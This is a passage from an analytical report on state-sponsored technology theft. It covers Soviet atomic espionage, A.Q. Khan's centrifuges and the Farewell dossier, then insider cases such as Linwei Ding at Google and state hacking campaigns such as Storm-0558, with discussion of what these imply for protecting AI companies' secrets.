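The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, followed the American plutonium design. In his history *Stalin and the Bomb*, Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence. By that estimate, spying saved two to three years. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summarised his view more loosely as "months or even years". Haynes gives no number, but thinks the spies let the Soviet Union avoid approaches that had failed for the Americans and finish at a fraction of the cost and time. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, suggests that the stolen data may have saved little time because Soviet scientists checked it so laboriously, though it surely spared them a good deal of uncertainty.

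Two to three years seems a reasonable upper estimate of the time spying saved. The Soviet Union had the design in 1945, four years before its test, and much of the delay had other causes. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, estimated that finding a hundred tons of uranium oxide in Germany saved a year on the first experimental reactor. The first plutonium reactor later had to close for a year. Spying could not have shortened these delays by much, although knowing which methods worked kept the Soviet Union from wasting scarce uranium and manpower on other methods.

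Germany was at war with the United States and had its own nuclear project, but Haynes knows of no successful German penetration of the Manhattan Project. The British report that reached Washington and Moscow never reached Berlin. German intelligence in America was inept. The FBI turned its radio operator into a double agent almost as soon as he arrived, and then decided what he told Berlin.

Germany is an imperfect comparison with the Soviet Union. It had the motive and the scientists, but it had decided not to build a bomb and its project employed perhaps a thousand people, so it was not a determined state in the sense used here. Its failure is therefore better evidence that persistence matters than that the defences were good, since they did not stop the Soviet Union.

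### Urenco's centrifuges in Pakistan and Libya

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up a company called Urenco in the early 1970s to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. These are tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate uranium-235, the kind that reactors and bombs need, from the slightly heavier uranium-238. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in 1972 with FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner.

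Khan's job was not central to the programme, but he knew German and Dutch, and in late 1974 he spent just over two weeks at the enrichment plant in Almelo translating reports on an advanced German centrifuge. After India exploded a nuclear device that May, he had written to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. In 1975 his employer grew suspicious and moved him to other work. That December he left for Pakistan with centrifuge designs and the names of companies that supplied the parts.

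Pakistan built two types of centrifuge from what Khan brought. The P-1 followed an early Dutch design, and the P-2 followed a German one with a stronger steel rotor. Khan's laboratory at Kahuta enriched a little uranium in 1978 and was making weapons-grade material by the mid-1980s. Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998. A single insider was enough to get the designs, but Pakistan also needed foreign parts, years of work and tacit knowledge that wasn't in the drawings.

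A list of convictions would omit Khan's case. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, for letters he had sent from Pakistan asking for more information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not properly served the summons.

Khan went on to sell the technology. Libya, one of his customers, received 20 complete P-1 centrifuges in 1997 with parts for about 200 more, and later ordered 10,000 of the P-2 type. In October 2003 Western governments had a ship carrying parts to Libya diverted and searched. Libya gave up its programme that December. International inspectors found that it had set up a few small groups of centrifuges but had not enriched any uranium.

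Libya had also tried to develop a centrifuge in the 1980s with the help of a hired foreign expert, but it still had no working machine when he left in 1992. A researcher who stopped counting that year would record a failure. One who stopped in 2000 would record a successful acquisition, and one who stopped in 2004 would add that Libya never managed to use what it acquired. Iraq obtained Urenco designs in the late 1980s from German engineers who had worked for another Urenco contractor, so closing Khan's route would not have prevented that leak.

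### The Farewell documents

The atomic and centrifuge cases each concern one technology, but in the early 1980s Western governments learned the full list of technologies the Soviet Union wanted. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel whose job was to evaluate stolen technology, gave French intelligence 4,000 photographed documents. The French, who called him Farewell, shared them with the United States in 1981. The documents exposed Line X, the KGB branch that collected science and technology abroad, according to *The Farewell Dossier* by Gus Weiss, who worked on technology policy at the White House and read the material.

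Line X served the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in Russian), which oversaw Soviet weapons production. Weapons designers told the VPK what they needed, and it turned their requests into "requirements", each for particular documents, a piece of equipment or both. It then gave these requirements to the KGB, the GRU, allied services in Eastern Europe and civilian bodies such as the trade ministry. One requirement from the 1970s was for samples and documentation of computer memory for a cruise missile.

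*Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, made the results public. It named no author. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent a copy to an acquaintance and hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that its style might look familiar.

| | Soviet requirements |
|---|---|
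| Issued each year, early 1980s | More than 3,500 |
| Met each year | About one-third, with the rest still targeted |
| Fully met, 1976–80 | More than 3,500 |
| Expected to be fully met, 1981–85 | More than 5,000 |
| Share of those met in 1976–80 that the Soviets judged most significant | 5 to 10% |

The National Academies later gave the same total for 1976–80 in almost the same words, so their agreement adds nothing to it.

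Weiss gives a higher success rate, saying that Line X had fulfilled two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. He was writing about the KGB's collectors rather than the whole programme. He also gives no period, so his figure may cover several years and be consistent with the white paper's. If an unmet requirement has the white paper's one-in-three chance of being met each year, the formula for repeated attempts gives 56% after two years, 70% (within Weiss's range) after three and 80% after four.

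That calculation overstates the collectors' success in one respect. They would have met the easy requirements first, so the remaining ones would be harder and the yearly rate would fall. About 90% of the documents they obtained were unclassified, and a typical requirement was much easier to meet than one for a crown jewel. The 1976–80 figures imply between 175 and 350 successes of the most significant kind. The white paper does not give the number of equally significant requirements that went unmet, so nobody can calculate a success rate for the most important targets.

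The Pentagon took the one-third rate as strong evidence that Western security and export controls were having some effect. They probably were, though a requirement could also go unmet because it was vague or because the collectors were busy with other requirements. The Soviet ministries that reported the benefits had reasons to exaggerate them, but some of the gains still look large. By the Soviets' own estimate, documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter saved about five years of development.

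The supercomputer is the best example of a technology the Soviet Union wanted and did not get. Soviet leaders thought it inexcusable for a superpower not to have one. But the United States had refused since 1974 to export its most powerful computers, Line X never obtained the designs, and Soviet engineers could not build such a machine on their own. Meanwhile, Soviet collectors were buying and smuggling thousands of pieces of chipmaking equipment, which shows that a state can acquire a great deal of technology and still fail to get a high-priority item.

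Vetrov's documents also show how badly the assumption of independence can fail. They named more than 200 Line X officers and contained over 100 leads to the officers' recruits. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources, which according to Weiss caused Line X to collapse in Europe, though some of the GRU's officers escaped exposure. One defector did more than many separate arrests could have, because the same office in Moscow ran all the routes that looked separate to the companies being robbed.

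At Weiss's suggestion, the CIA also used the list to pass altered goods to Line X, including faulty computer chips and turbines that appeared to work and later failed. The Soviets would have recorded these deliveries as requirements met. Weiss calls the operation a great success, though he may be biased because he proposed it. Still, his account is a reason not to treat every acquisition as a gain for the thief.

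### Why famous thefts mislead

A list of famous thefts leaves out every technology that stayed secret, so its success rate is always 100%. Adding only the famous failures does not remove the bias. Suppose a state tries to steal 100 technologies and gets 40. If historians write about half of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, readers will find 20 successes and three failures, a success rate of 87% rather than 40%.

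This bias is the opposite of the one in court records, where arrests make failures easier to see. When states try to acquire a whole technology, their successes tend to become public. A copied bomb explodes, a copied centrifuge turns up in a third country, or an archive opens and somebody writes a book about it. A state that searched for years and found nothing seldom discloses that.

Individual spies can stay hidden much longer than the theft itself. *Project SOLO and the Seborers* (Klehr and Haynes, 2019), which introduced the fourth known Soviet spy at Los Alamos, points out that the public knew of only two until 1995. Haynes told Smithsonian Magazine, for its article *George Koval*, that historians knew "next to nothing" about the extent of the GRU's spying on the atomic bomb project before Koval's case came to light. A count of stolen technologies should still include the bomb only once,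 even though the number of known spies at Los Alamos has doubled since 1995.

A researcher also can't correct a sample of successes by looking for failures to balance it. Three successes (the Soviet bomb, Pakistan's centrifuges and the F-18 radar) and three failures (the German bomb, Libya's first centrifuge project and the Soviet supercomputer) give a success rate of 50%, but only because the researcher chose one failure for each success.

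A fair sample would start from a list of technologies drawn up before the outcomes were known. On the attacker's side, the VPK's requirements are the closest to such a list, but they would be far more useful if the full list were public, with each item's priority and the date, if any, on which collectors met it. On the owner's side, South Korea's official list of national core technologies could be used. A researcher would take every technology on the list in a given year, including those that no foreign state seems to have wanted, and find out which had leaked within ten years.

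The researcher would also have to record how hard each state tried. Otherwise, Germany's lack of interest would be counted as a success for American security. Acquisition and use need separate dates, as Libya's case shows. Independent invention also has to be recorded separately, because it is easy to mistake for theft. In 1948, Fuchs gave Moscow information about an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb, so an outsider might assume that spies also supplied the design for the two-stage weapon the Soviet Union tested in 1955. Holloway interprets the documents as showing that Soviet scientists worked out that design themselves.

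Even a careful sample would leave a wide margin of error. If a state had obtained 15 out of 30 comparable technologies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. Thirty cases would also be hard to find, because establishing whether the state obtained a technology takes records from both sides, and most of the GRU's records are still closed.

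## Theft by insiders

Klaus Fuchs and Abdul Qadeer Khan both stole secrets they saw while doing their jobs, as insiders typically do. Because reading the files is part of the job, the theft looks like ordinary work until the files go somewhere they shouldn't.

Some insiders are recruited by outsiders, who usually offer money or a job, while others volunteer. ITIF recounts that Dongfan Chung, an engineer at the aerospace company Rockwell and later at Boeing, wrote to an institute in Harbin in 1979 to offer his help, and that by the mid-1980s Chinese aviation bodies were suggesting topics for his lectures and sending him technical questions. A state may also place someone in a job, as North Korea does with remote workers who use false names. Other insiders steal for a new employer or their own start-up, and may seek a state's support only afterwards.

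ITIF divides insiders into those who leave with files, those who stay and keep passing on new ones, and those who let other thieves in. American prosecutors allege that a product manager at a French aerospace company's office in Suzhou put malicious software from a Chinese intelligence officer onto the company's computers. The office's IT security manager allegedly kept Chinese intelligence informed about the company's investigation. An employer that relies on security staff to catch insiders therefore has to consider that one of those staff may be working with the thieves.

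### From access to delivery

In an insider theft, someone with access develops a motive, collects the material, removes it and delivers it. Access rarely looks suspicious. An employer can give it to fewer people, but some employees need it to do their work.

Employers usually can't see an insider's motive to steal develop. One Apple engineer, later accused of stealing self-driving-car secrets, accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company and waited more than four months to tell Apple. During that time he could learn what his next employer wanted while still working for Apple.

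Theft is easier to notice when an insider copies many files, or files unrelated to their work. But Xiaorong You, a chemist at Coca-Cola, photographed her screen to get around the company's security measures. She had access to secret formulas for food-can coatings that had cost their developers about $120 million. A jury convicted her in 2021.

Insiders often leave a record when they take material, such as an upload to a personal account or a copy on a portable drive. Delivering it may mean taking it across a border. In 2013 American customs officers searched the luggage of a departing Chinese crop-research delegation and found envelopes of labelled seeds. A government geneticist recognised some of the markings as those of Ventria Bioscience, a company that grows rice for medical use, and the FBI then found matching seeds in the freezer of a Ventria rice breeder.

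Sometimes the owner notices a theft only when somebody uses the secret. Wei Pang left the American chip company Avago in 2009 for a post at Tianjin University. Avago learned of its loss when his former boss visited his laboratory there and recognised the company's technology. In the later stages of a theft, the owner can be much surer that it is happening but has less left to protect.

### Linwei Ding at Google

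Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and wrote software for the data centres that train its AI models. On 21 May 2022 he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to the original indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024). In June a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November he sent a Zhisuan group chat a document that claimed experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

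Google had most of the expected defences. It logged file transfers, limited access to people whose jobs required it, and restricted the network access of employees travelling in China. It also compared where employees logged in with where they scanned their badges. Ding changed the form of the files before uploading them, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that he seemed to be at work.

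In early December 2023 Google noticed new uploads to a second account. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Google found those only after it learned, on about 29 December, that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. By then more than 19 months had passed since the first upload. The FBI carried out its first search on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

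The indictment mentioned more than 500 files. By the end of the case, the government counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The trade secrets in the case did not include any model's weights.

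In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called this the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. It cited Ding's application to a government talent plan in Shanghai and evidence that he meant to help two state-controlled entities build an AI supercomputer and develop chips.

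According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, for lack of evidence that Ding had intended or known that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The evidence was insufficient because prosecutors had built the theft charges on uploads that ended in spring 2023, while their evidence of his plans with state entities came from that autumn. Ding also downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, after signing the statement that he had deleted them, but the judge said at a hearing that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

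The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October. That month the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Chenguang Gong, the engineer who took missile-detection files, received 46 months, according to the Justice Department.

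Ding's case probably counts as a failed attempt. His lawyers argued that there was no evidence he meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling quoted by Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. But Ding had the files in a personal cloud account for more than a year and spent nearly five months of that time in China, so it would be hard to prove that nobody else saw them.

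### Xiaoqing Zheng at GE Power

General Electric (GE) hired Xiaoqing Zheng in 2008 to work on the seals that stop gas and steam from leaking inside turbines. He joined China's Thousand Talents Program in 2012. Two years later GE's security staff learned that he had copied 19,020 files from a work computer to a thumb drive, but he kept his job. In 2015 he set up a company in Nanjing that supplied parts for aircraft engines, and according to ITIF, GE never told him that this was unacceptable. GE later learned from public websites that he was doing the same kind of work for Chinese organisations as he did for GE.

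Zhang Zhaoxi, a relative by marriage, founded another turbine-parts company in Liaoning around 2016, according to the US Department of Justice indictment (2019).

A talk on turbines that Zheng gave at a Nanjing university in 2017 exposed him. The FBI suspected that the talk contained GE's information and tipped off the company. GE then found more than 400 encrypted and renamed files on his computer, according to the appeal ruling published by FindLaw. In 2018 Zheng hid company files inside another file and emailed it to himself, and his employment ended that summer.

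The US Department of Justice's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* quotes an official who called the case "textbook economic espionage". In March 2022, a jury convicted the engineer, Zheng, of conspiracy, but on 11 other counts it either acquitted him or failed to agree. He received 24 months in prison and a $7,500 fine. The conspiracy conviction doesn't show how much of GE's technology Chinese manufacturers received or could use.

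### A turbine engineer and a memory-chip manager

American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, made the electronics and software that controlled wind turbines. Its largest customer was the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel. According to the Justice Department, Sinovel recruited Dejan Karabasevic, who ran an engineering department at American Superconductor's Austrian subsidiary, and persuaded him to take the source code for the control software. He downloaded the code in March 2011. Sinovel promised him a contract worth about $1.7 million.

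Sinovel then stopped accepting deliveries, although it owed more than $100 million for earlier ones and had agreed to buy over $700 million more. American Superconductor discovered the theft about three months later, when its engineers found a Sinovel turbine running software that the company had not released. Karabasevic confessed, and an Austrian court sent him to prison. In January 2018, an American jury convicted Sinovel of trade-secret theft and related crimes, though not of economic espionage. The Justice Department put American Superconductor's losses at more than $550 million. Sinovel obtained and used the source code within months through a single recruited insider, because working code can go straight into a turbine.

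A memory-chip process is much harder to copy. The former Samsung manager accused of passing the company's 18-nanometre process to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) left for the Chinese company in 2016. South Korean prosecutors charged him at the start of 2024, and a trial court in Seoul sentenced him to seven years in prison in February 2025. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people over a newer Samsung process, alleging that one former researcher had copied out hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before joining CXMT. Software that watches a company's network for unusual file transfers would not detect copying by hand.

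CXMT became a large maker of memory chips, which is consistent with the prosecutors' account. But the company also hired many experienced Korean engineers, whose tacit knowledge would have helped even without any notes.

### Motives and detection times

INSA (2021), a paper from an association of American intelligence agencies and contractors, argues that employers need to understand what drives insiders before they can design good safeguards. Motives are often mixed. Karabasevic was promised money. Chung told the institute in Harbin that he was proud of what people had achieved for "the motherland" and regretted that he had contributed nothing. According to the prosecutor, Zheng wanted to enrich himself and to benefit China. Rongshu offered Ding about $178,000 a year before the bonus and shares, which is not an extraordinary salary for a Silicon Valley engineer, so the title and the chance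 to own part of a company may have mattered more.

Patriotic statements are weaker evidence of motive than they seem. Ding wrote in his talent-plan application that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. He was applying for Chinese government support, so he had an obvious reason to write that, whether or not it was why he took the files.

The share of thefts that involve insiders is uncertain. In the CSIS survey, 46% of the cases with a known actor and intent involved cyber espionage, so insiders who did no hacking could account for at most 54%. Their share is probably lower, because the remaining cases also include other kinds of spying. Prosecutions suggest a higher share, but they undercount hackers because courts rarely reach those who stay abroad.

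Detection times vary even more.

| Insider | First known copying or delivery | Discovery or action | Delay | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karabasevic | March 2011 | June 2011 | 3 months | Unreleased software on a customer's turbine |
| Ding | May 2022 | December 2023 | 19 months | News of his pitch to investors in Beijing |
| Zheng | 2014 | 2017 or 2018 | 3 to 4 years | FBI tip about a talk in Nanjing |
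| Samsung manager | 2016 | 2023 | About 7 years | Criminal investigation |
| Chung | 1985 | 2006 | About 21 years | FBI investigation |

The median delay is three to four years, but these five well-known cases are not representative of all insider thefts. They exclude undiscovered thefts, which makes the delays look too short. They also exclude employees caught on the first day, because such cases rarely become famous.

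The last column shows that the company's own monitoring did not reveal the full theft in any of the five cases. Google got an internal warning in December 2023 but accepted Ding's explanation for about three weeks, during which he downloaded the files and booked his flight. GE got an internal warning in 2014 but kept Zheng on for about four years. In these two cases, a thorough search of each man's earlier activity as soon as the first warning came would have helped more than better monitoring.

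### Whether insiders do the most damage

ITIF calls insiders who stay in their jobs "uniquely damaging" because they can keep a foreign state up to date, while material from a single theft becomes outdated. It supports this with individual cases but doesn't count losses by channel or compare insiders with hackers, so the claim is an experienced analyst's judgment.

The FBI found more than 250,000 pages of company documents at Chung's house. He could also answer questions. In 1987 a Chinese aviation organisation asked him for help with several technical problems, including the development of a space shuttle orbiter. An insider who can explain why a design works, or which approach has already failed, passes on tacit knowledge as well as documents.

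But outsiders can also have long access. ITIF itself describes a case against two hackers connected with China's Ministry of State Security who allegedly targeted companies from 2006 to 2018. A thief can also do serious damage without long access. Karabasevic took the source code in one theft, and it was valuable because it was finished and ready to use.

Theft by insiders is therefore probably the most damaging kind for secrets that depend on skill and explanation. A hacker can do just as much harm as an insider if the secret is a file that works as soon as someone has a full copy. Model weights are closer to that kind of secret, but algorithmic insights depend more on skill and explanation, so an AI company has reason to worry about insiders even if its weights are safe.

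### Spying on AI companies

There is still little public evidence that states recruit people inside AI companies. Ding's case is the best documented, and after the August ruling it does not establish that he intended to benefit the Chinese state. Most of the other evidence consists of warnings.

On 25 June 2026 David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that China was using spies, hackers, academic collaboration and investment to take American technology. Witnesses described thefts that included recent AI advances, according to *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026). In July former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Former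 intelligence officials may know of cases that they cannot discuss, but we cannot estimate from their public testimony how often spies try to recruit AI employees or how often they succeed.

States may approach insiders more often in the future. A later paper by INSA lists AI among the fields where foreign dominance would matter most, and reports that the use of commercial, public and stolen data to target individuals has grown since 2021. AI researchers are easy to find because many publish under their own names and list their employers online. By October 2025, the FBI had moved about a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, according to Washington Post figures cited by ITIF. Some of those agents came from counterintelligence and cybercrime.

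North Korea's remote workers are a better-documented threat, although most seem to want wages more than secrets. They apply for jobs under stolen or invented identities. People in the United States often help by receiving the company's laptops and keeping them running, so that the workers appear to be in the country. The Justice Department said in June 2025 that one set of schemes had placed workers at more than 100 American companies. A court sentenced an Arizona woman to more than eight years in prison for hosting laptops for another scheme, which reached 309 American businesses.

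The wages help fund North Korea's weapons programmes, but the access can be valuable too. In one of the 2025 cases, a conspirator abroad allegedly obtained export-controlled files from a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The cases show that a state can get people onto company payrolls without recruiting existing employees, though they don't show that North Korea has obtained a frontier model.

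### The dispute over vetting

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda set with help from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, includes vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities. The reasoning is that AI companies face foreign states whose abilities exceed what any single company can handle. A company can check references and criminal records, for example, but it can't search classified intelligence files. Vetting was not among the ten most important priorities, which included tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights and a national policy to deter theft.

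ITIF goes further and wants the United States to blacklist Chinese universities whose students have been linked to thefts, and to refuse visas to applicants from them. At the June hearing John Yang, who heads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, called for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Other critics at the hearing argued that broad measures against students and researchers of Chinese descent would weaken American security. In April 2025 the judge in Ding's case also raised the possibility of bias, saying he could not "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

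When thieves are rare, screening and bans affect mostly innocent people, which supports Yang's side. Suppose 2,000 people at an AI company have sensitive access and two of them would steal for a foreign state. A check that catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag, on average, 1.6 thieves and about 100 innocent people. Now suppose that 600 of the 2,000 are of Chinese descent and that both thieves are among them, which is the assumption most favourable to an ethnic rule. Excluding the whole group would stop both thieves, but it would also exclude 598 innocent employees, whom competitors abroad could hire. The rule would also miss thieves who are not of Chinese descent, such as Karabasevic.

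Even a narrower test produces many false alarms. ITIF cites a 2019 newspaper report that about 600 recruits of the Thousand Talents program worked for American companies. Zheng was one of them, but prosecutors have charged only a small fraction of the group with theft.

False alarms do less harm if the response is mild, such as a confidential review of someone's file transfers, than if it is a dismissal, which can end a career. An employer with a very valuable secret could reasonably investigate 100 people to find one or two thieves, provided that it doesn't treat a flag as a finding of guilt.

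Checks before hiring would probably have missed Ding, who began copying files three years after he joined, and Chung, who had worked at Rockwell for six years when he wrote to Harbin. Such checks are much more useful against false identities, because interviewing remote workers and handing them their laptops in person makes it harder for them to pose as someone else. For existing employees, there is better support for requiring everyone to disclose outside work and investigating large data transfers whoever makes them. GE could have applied both measures to Zheng by 2015 without considering where he was born.

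## Theft by computer intrusion

Unlike an insider, an intruder has to gain access to the files from outside. But an intruder can work from a country that won't extradite them, try many companies at once and keep trying after a failure.

### How an intrusion runs

State intruders often start with an account or machine that may be unimportant itself and is far from the secret they want. They use it to learn how the network is laid out, then move towards the secret, often with stolen passwords or other credentials that make them look like legitimate users. They copy the files and send the copies out, trying to hide the transfer among ordinary traffic. They may also leave themselves a way back in to steal newer files.

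Some intruders get in through a zero-day, a software flaw that attackers find before the software's maker knows about it, so no fix exists when they first use it. Others use a supply-chain compromise, in which they break into a supplier and reach its customers through the software it sends them or its access to their systems.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response unit, investigated in 2025. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 32% of them, deceiving someone over the phone in 11%, and sending a deceptive email in only 6%. On average, attackers started using a flaw an estimated seven days before its fix came out. This doesn't mean that most attacks use zero-days (flaws with no fix yet), because a minority of flaws that attackers used for months before a fix could produce that average.

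### Five intrusions

**Nortel.** By 2000, intruders were inside the network of Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications equipment maker. Brian Shields, who led the company's internal investigation, told The Wall Street Journal in 2012 that they had used seven passwords stolen from senior executives, including the chief executive. They copied technical papers, research reports, business plans and emails. Nortel discovered the intrusion in 2004 and changed the passwords, but Shields said this did not remove the intruders, who appeared to be working from China. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2009. It had other serious problems, including an accounting scandal, so nobody can say how much the theft contributed.

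**Operation Aurora.** In January 2010 Google announced that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property. ITIF says the intruders got portions of Google's source code and also targeted several dozen other companies, including Intel and Morgan Stanley. They got in during 2009, when a Google employee clicked on a link in a message, and Google noticed in December. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and industry experts, says in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Google was the only victim that both confirmed the attack and publicly blamed China. If Google had kept quiet too, the public record might not include the operation at all.

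**The F-35.** In April 2009 The Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had been in the computer systems of the F-35, an American fighter jet programme, since at least 2007 and had copied several terabytes of data. They had got in through contractors. The newspaper's sources said that the most vital systems, such as flight controls and sensors, were isolated from the internet. Jensen (2023), in *How the Chinese Communist Party Uses Cyber Espionage*, says that most of the stolen files concerned the aircraft's design, performance and electronics, and that the intruders compromised its self-diagnostic system. In a related case, Su Bin admitted conspiring with two people in China between 2008 and 2014 to break into the networks of American companies, including Boeing, to get military data.

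**APT10** is security researchers' name for a Chinese hacking group that, from about 2014, broke into companies that run other firms' computer systems, each of which can have access to many clients' networks. PwC and BAE Systems exposed the campaign in April 2017. The next year, American prosecutors charged two alleged members, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, with working for China's Ministry of State Security. Jensen reports that they allegedly stole data from more than 45 companies in at least 12 American states, in fields from oil exploration to computer processors. That total mostly reflects an older series of direct intrusions, so it doesn't show how many clients the group reached through service providers.

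**Microsoft's signing key.** In June 2023 the US State Department noticed unusual access to its email. A Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 had obtained a signing key that Microsoft's systems used to certify that a user had logged in. With the key, the group could pose as the owner of essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service. It got into the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

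The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that this intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but it still worked two years later. It should have opened only consumer accounts, but a separate flaw let it open government and business accounts too. Microsoft had no automatic warning about old keys of this kind and lacked security controls that other cloud companies had. The Board called the company's security culture inadequate.

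The State Department detected the intruders because it had paid Microsoft for more detailed logs and built its own alert from them. The alert had produced false alarms before, but the department's security staff investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day.

Microsoft could not tell the Board how or when the group got the key. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses and was still investigating them nine months later. In September 2023 it published a probable explanation. It privately admitted in November that this explanation was inaccurate, but did not publicly correct it until the following March. Storm-0558 also had access to Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, through the compromised device of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft thinks the two intrusions are probably connected, but has no direct evidence.

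| Case | Earliest known access | Discovery | Time undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nortel | 2000 | 2004 | About 4 years |
| Operation Aurora | 2009 | December 2009 | Less than a year |
| F-35 | 2007 | By April 2009 | Up to about 2 years |
| APT10, service providers | About 2014 | By April 2017 | Up to about 3 years |
| Microsoft, mailboxes | May 2023 | June 2023 | About a month |
| Microsoft, signing key | Unknown, 2016 or later | June 2023 | Unknown, up to 7 years |

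The last two rows describe the same operation. A company that looked only at the first of these rows would think it had found the thieves within a month, even though they might have had its most valuable secret for years. The one-month figure is also uncertain, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days.

One group may be behind two of these cases. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Google linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Aurora, which had tried to find out where companies kept the keys to their login systems. Google also linked that entity to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose login devices tens of millions of people used. If Google is right, a single group pursued this kind of secret for 14 years.

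### Counting intrusions

Jensen told Congress that there had been 90 Chinese espionage campaigns since 2000. His count comes from the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, which stops in 2020, so it works out at about four campaigns a year. Of the 90, only 32 targeted private organisations, most often in information technology (seven), health (five) and energy (four). The stolen material included blueprints for drones, specifications for stealth fighters and designs for nuclear power plants.

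Four campaigns a year sounds low because a single campaign can have dozens of victims. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counts intrusion attempts instead. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the bureau logged 2.4 million attempts a day against government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million a day in 2025. Most were presumably automated probes with little chance of getting in. Neither count measures successful thefts.

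A fall in recorded intrusions is also hard to interpret. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would not use hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. ITIF cites a tally by the security company FireEye in which compromises by Chinese state-backed groups fell from 60 in early 2013 to fewer than 10 by mid-2016. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warned at the time that the hackers might only have become stealthier. ITIF calls the agreement naive. Later indictments show that the hacking continued, but they can't establish whether it decreased.

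### How long intruders stay undetected

Kutscher reports that the median time from entry to discovery in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Briefly's *M-Trends 2026* gives the 2015 median as 146 days. Part of the drop since 2015 probably comes from the growth of ransomware, since criminals who want a ransom have to tell their victims about the intrusion.

Spies have no such reason, and the median for espionage was 122 days. Some groups hide in network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't cover, and intruders using one kind of malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so in at least half of the espionage cases, such a company would no longer have had a record of how the intruders got in.

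Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases, up from 43% in 2024. An outsider told them in another 34%, according to Briefly. The median time to discovery was 25 days when an outsider gave the warning and nine days when the victim found the intruders, according to longform.social. These figures combine crime and espionage, and the share of espionage cases in which an outsider gave the warning could be quite different.

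Like the insider delays, these medians leave out undiscovered thefts, and they cover only cases that Mandiant investigated. Still, four months is long enough to explore a large network, and a company whose plan depends on catching a state within days is relying on a median that doesn't apply to state intrusions.

### Entry and acquisition

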